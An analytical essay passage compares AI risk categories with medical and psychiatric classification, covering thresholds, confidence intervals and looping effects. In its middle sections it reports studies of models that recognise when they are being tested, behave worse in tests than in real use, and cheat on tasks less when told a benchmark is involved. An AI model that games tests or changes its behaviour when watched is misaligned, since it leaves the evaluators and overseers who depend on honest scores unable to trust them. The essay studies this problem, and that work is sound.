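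Some evidence suggests that the broad categories last. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to sort about 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They deliberately avoided starting from an existing taxonomy, yet their 12 categories covered the risks that experts had already named. The study mostly added detail that the experts had missed, such as distinct kinds of privacy violation. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and in a test sample about three in ten of the posts that the filter selected did not belong, so the study is weak evidence of how common each harm is, though better evidence of which headings people need.

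Tests and thresholds become outdated faster for AI than for disease. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its first and second risk reports, but kept both categories. So a category's identifier and its description of the harm can probably stay the same for years, even if its tests become outdated within months.

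### A handful of models

The American comparability ratio for influenza and pneumonia comes from more than 70,000 deaths, and its 95% confidence interval extends only about half a percent either side. A dangerous-capability category may cover fewer than twenty models. Suppose that evaluators rate 20 models under an old and a new definition of "High". The right-hand column of this invented example has the same proportions with a thousand times as many cases:

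| | 20 models | 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| High under both definitions | 7 | 7,000 |
| High under the old definition only | 1 | 1,000 |
| High under the new definition only | 3 | 3,000 |
| Comparability ratio | 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 | 10,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1.25 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.81 to 1.94 | 1.23 to 1.27 |

The interval depends on how many cases changed rating. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is the square root of that number divided by the product of the two totals, which for the 20 models is √(4 ÷ (8 × 10)), or about 0.22. Multiplying and dividing 1.25 by e^(1.96 × 0.22) gives the interval. The new definition could cover a fifth fewer models than the old one or almost twice as many, and that range is too wide for anyone to responsibly use the ratio to adjust an old series.

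Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the models as independent. Models from one developer share data and training methods, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they count as only one case.

With so few models, though, an evaluator can name the four that changed rating and explain why each did, which a statistician cannot do for thousands of reclassified deaths. Readers would learn more from that list than from the ratio. An evaluator who needs a statistic can often get a better one from the tasks than from the models. If a model succeeded on 19 of 38 tasks, and the tasks were a random sample of their kind, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Four times as many tasks would roughly halve that range, but they would also cost four times as much to build and run, which is a serious obstacle when each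 takes a human expert days.

### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people, unlike bacteria, can change because of how others classify them. Once enough of them have changed, the old description no longer fits, so experts revise it, and people respond to the new one. Hacking called this a looping effect, and his best-known example was multiple personality disorder. Psychiatrists considered it very rare until the 1970s. DSM-III made it a separate category in 1980, doctors began to look for it, and books and television programmes spread the typical story. Thousands of Americans were soon diagnosed with it, and new patients reported many more personalities than earlier ones had. Hacking thought their distress was real and that the category had shaped how they expressed it.

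Measuring deaths has little effect on the deaths themselves, although it can affect how doctors certify them. Measuring AI systems can change the results more directly. Developers know which tests matter and can train models on similar tasks, so that scores rise faster than the ability the test is supposed to measure. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

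*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested how well twelve models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed model families. Part of this may reflect writing style, because the ratings of the real-use transcripts depended noticeably on which model had written them. The models were also asked directly whether a transcript came from a test, so the results show that they can recognise tests, but not that they do so unprompted or that they then act differently.

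The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing open-weight models' remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on their answers. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

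A newer model may be more sensitive to signs that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from a couple of days' work. One experiment compared attempts at a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than Opus 5.5 across a set of such traps, but it cheated on an ordinary coding task with an exploitable flaw. A low cheating score may therefore partly reflect how easily the model recognises the traps.

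This complicates comparisons between versions. If a 2027 model gets a better safety score than a 2026 model on the same anchor items, it may be safer or just better at recognising the items. Keeping the questions secret does not fully solve this, since a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was in a test.

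Testers can run the same model with and without a cue, as peralice did, and measure the difference, whereas psychiatrists can't compare how the same patient would present with and without the diagnostic category existing. Developers can also compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. These measurements should go in the results record beside the score.

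Reports on how test awareness affects AI models are still incomplete. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But it gave little indication of whether the choices got better or worse, which readers need to know to correct the score.

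### Conditions and possible uses

A diagnosis of pneumonia describes the patient's lungs, whereas many AI categories describe what somebody might do with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model in CB-1, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not in CB-2, which concerns novel ones. One reason is that the model has limited ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise". That judgement depends on how scarce the expertise is, because the same model would add less to the danger if many more people acquired that expertise.

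Ratings can also change when a company learns something about its own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of that name, points out that Anthropic's risk rating for non-novel weapons got worse retroactively after the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety filter. The gap had not changed what the models could do. Some harms also arise when a model is withdrawn. Rowe and colleagues found people grieving over discontinued AI companions.

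One could conclude that a stable classification of AI risk is impossible, since half of what it measures lies outside the model. Medicine has met a version of this problem, though. HIV infection became much less deadly in rich countries after effective drug combinations arrived in 1996. Statisticians could measure that improvement because their category recorded the infection and left its deadliness to be worked out separately. AI evaluators can do the same by keeping a model's capabilities apart from the risk:

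| Event | What the model can do | Risk from the model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer finds a gap in a safety filter | Same | Higher than it had believed |
| Software makers fix the flaws the model can exploit | Same | Lower |
| A rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards | Same | Similar in total, but less on top of existing dangers |
| The developer trains the model further | May change | May change |

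In the third case, the total risk and the additional risk diverge. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* welcomes the company's decision to assess both.

The separation is never complete. OpenAI defines its Critical level for cybersecurity partly by attacks on well-protected targets, and what counts as well protected will change. The company's "net new" criterion handles this better by comparing a model's help with the tools available in about 2021. A fixed baseline will eventually seem dated, but it keeps the category's meaning from changing, and a company can add a second baseline when it needs one.

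### Scales instead of categories

A deeper objection, which also applies to medicine, is that editors may have so much trouble with boundaries because the things they classify have none. A person with four symptoms of depression gets no diagnosis and a person with five may get one, although they are more like each other than like someone with nine. The boundary is also partly arbitrary. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) quotes Robert Spitzer's explanation for requiring five symptoms: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." Patients near such a line probably account for some of the disagreement between doctors in the DSM-5 field trials.

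Psychiatrists and psychologists have developed several systems that measure people along dimensions instead of assigning them to categories. The US National Institute of Mental Health launched one, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), around 2010. Under RDoC, researchers study functions such as memory or the response to threat across the usual diagnoses, using evidence that ranges from genes to patients' own reports. RDoC has changed the way many researchers design their studies, but it was never meant for diagnosing patients and has not yet given doctors a replacement for the DSM. Researchers taking a similar approach have sorted people with psychosis into three biological types that cut across the standard diagnoses. Patients with a certain pattern of brain activity may respond better to the drug clozapine, but researchers have yet to confirm this. Outside Alzheimer's disease, no biological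 marker is yet accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis.

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) groups conditions using statistics on which symptoms occur together. Depression and generalised anxiety, which the DSM separates, both belong to a "distress" group, while phobias belong to a "fear" group, and both groups are part of a broader "internalising" spectrum. Psychiatry at the Margins reports that HiTOP's spectra are more stable than DSM diagnoses and have stronger links to outside evidence. Yet it recommends only adding HiTOP to the DSM's appendix, which suggests how hard the existing categories are to displace.

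Among official classifications, WHO's ICD-11 went furthest in replacing categories with a scale. ICD-10 had separate types of personality disorder, such as paranoid and dependent. ICD-11 replaced them with a single diagnosis that doctors grade as mild, moderate or severe, and they can add traits such as detachment. But WHO still had to divide the scale into codes and draw a line between mild disorder and "personality difficulty", which does not count as a disorder. It also let doctors record a "borderline pattern", largely because existing treatments and services used that diagnosis.

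Categories persist because people have to make decisions with them. An insurer has to decide whether to pay for a treatment, and a court has to decide whether a claimant was injured. The committee planning the next DSM makes a similar argument about doctors, who choose among a limited number of treatments. Its 2026 roadmap would therefore keep diagnoses and add severity ratings and symptoms that occur across diagnoses. DSM-5 already included measures of such symptoms, but in a back section, and many readers took them to be optional.

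A scale can also hide relevant details. The Global Assessment of Functioning, an older DSM scale, gave the same range of scores for serious symptoms and for serious impairment, so a doctor who saw only the number could not tell which the patient had. Similarly, a general index of AI capability can hide a specialised model's strengths.

Doctors handle blood pressure more sensibly. They record it as a number and use evidence about heart attacks and strokes to choose a threshold for treatment. When a committee lowers the threshold, more people qualify for treatment, but the old readings remain usable.

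### Measurements and thresholds for AI

Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration shows how readers lose information when a company publishes only whether it has crossed a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as being met when capabilities progress twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup.

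In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The September card for Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained doubling. In its early November prospectus, the company stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted in Cotra), and in the amended prospectus it stated that it had done so (quoted in Zinner). The official wording changed twice in about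 three months, while the few published estimates stayed close to 2.

An estimate with its uncertainty would have prepared readers better. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. That last figure may be lower because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would be a looping effect in the measurement itself. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

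But if a measurement has no threshold, a company can keep recording higher results without having to act on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a biology exercise. Graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not belong in CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have put it there.

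A company therefore needs both, as well as a rule for uncertain cases. If the interval is 1.5 to 2.8, a company that acts only when it is confident that the rate exceeds 2 would do nothing, while one that acts unless it is confident that the rate is below 2 would already have acted. OpenAI used the second rule when it treated Astra as Critical because it could not rule out that level. When a measurement is this imprecise, the choice of rule matters far more than whether the threshold is 1.9 or 2.1.
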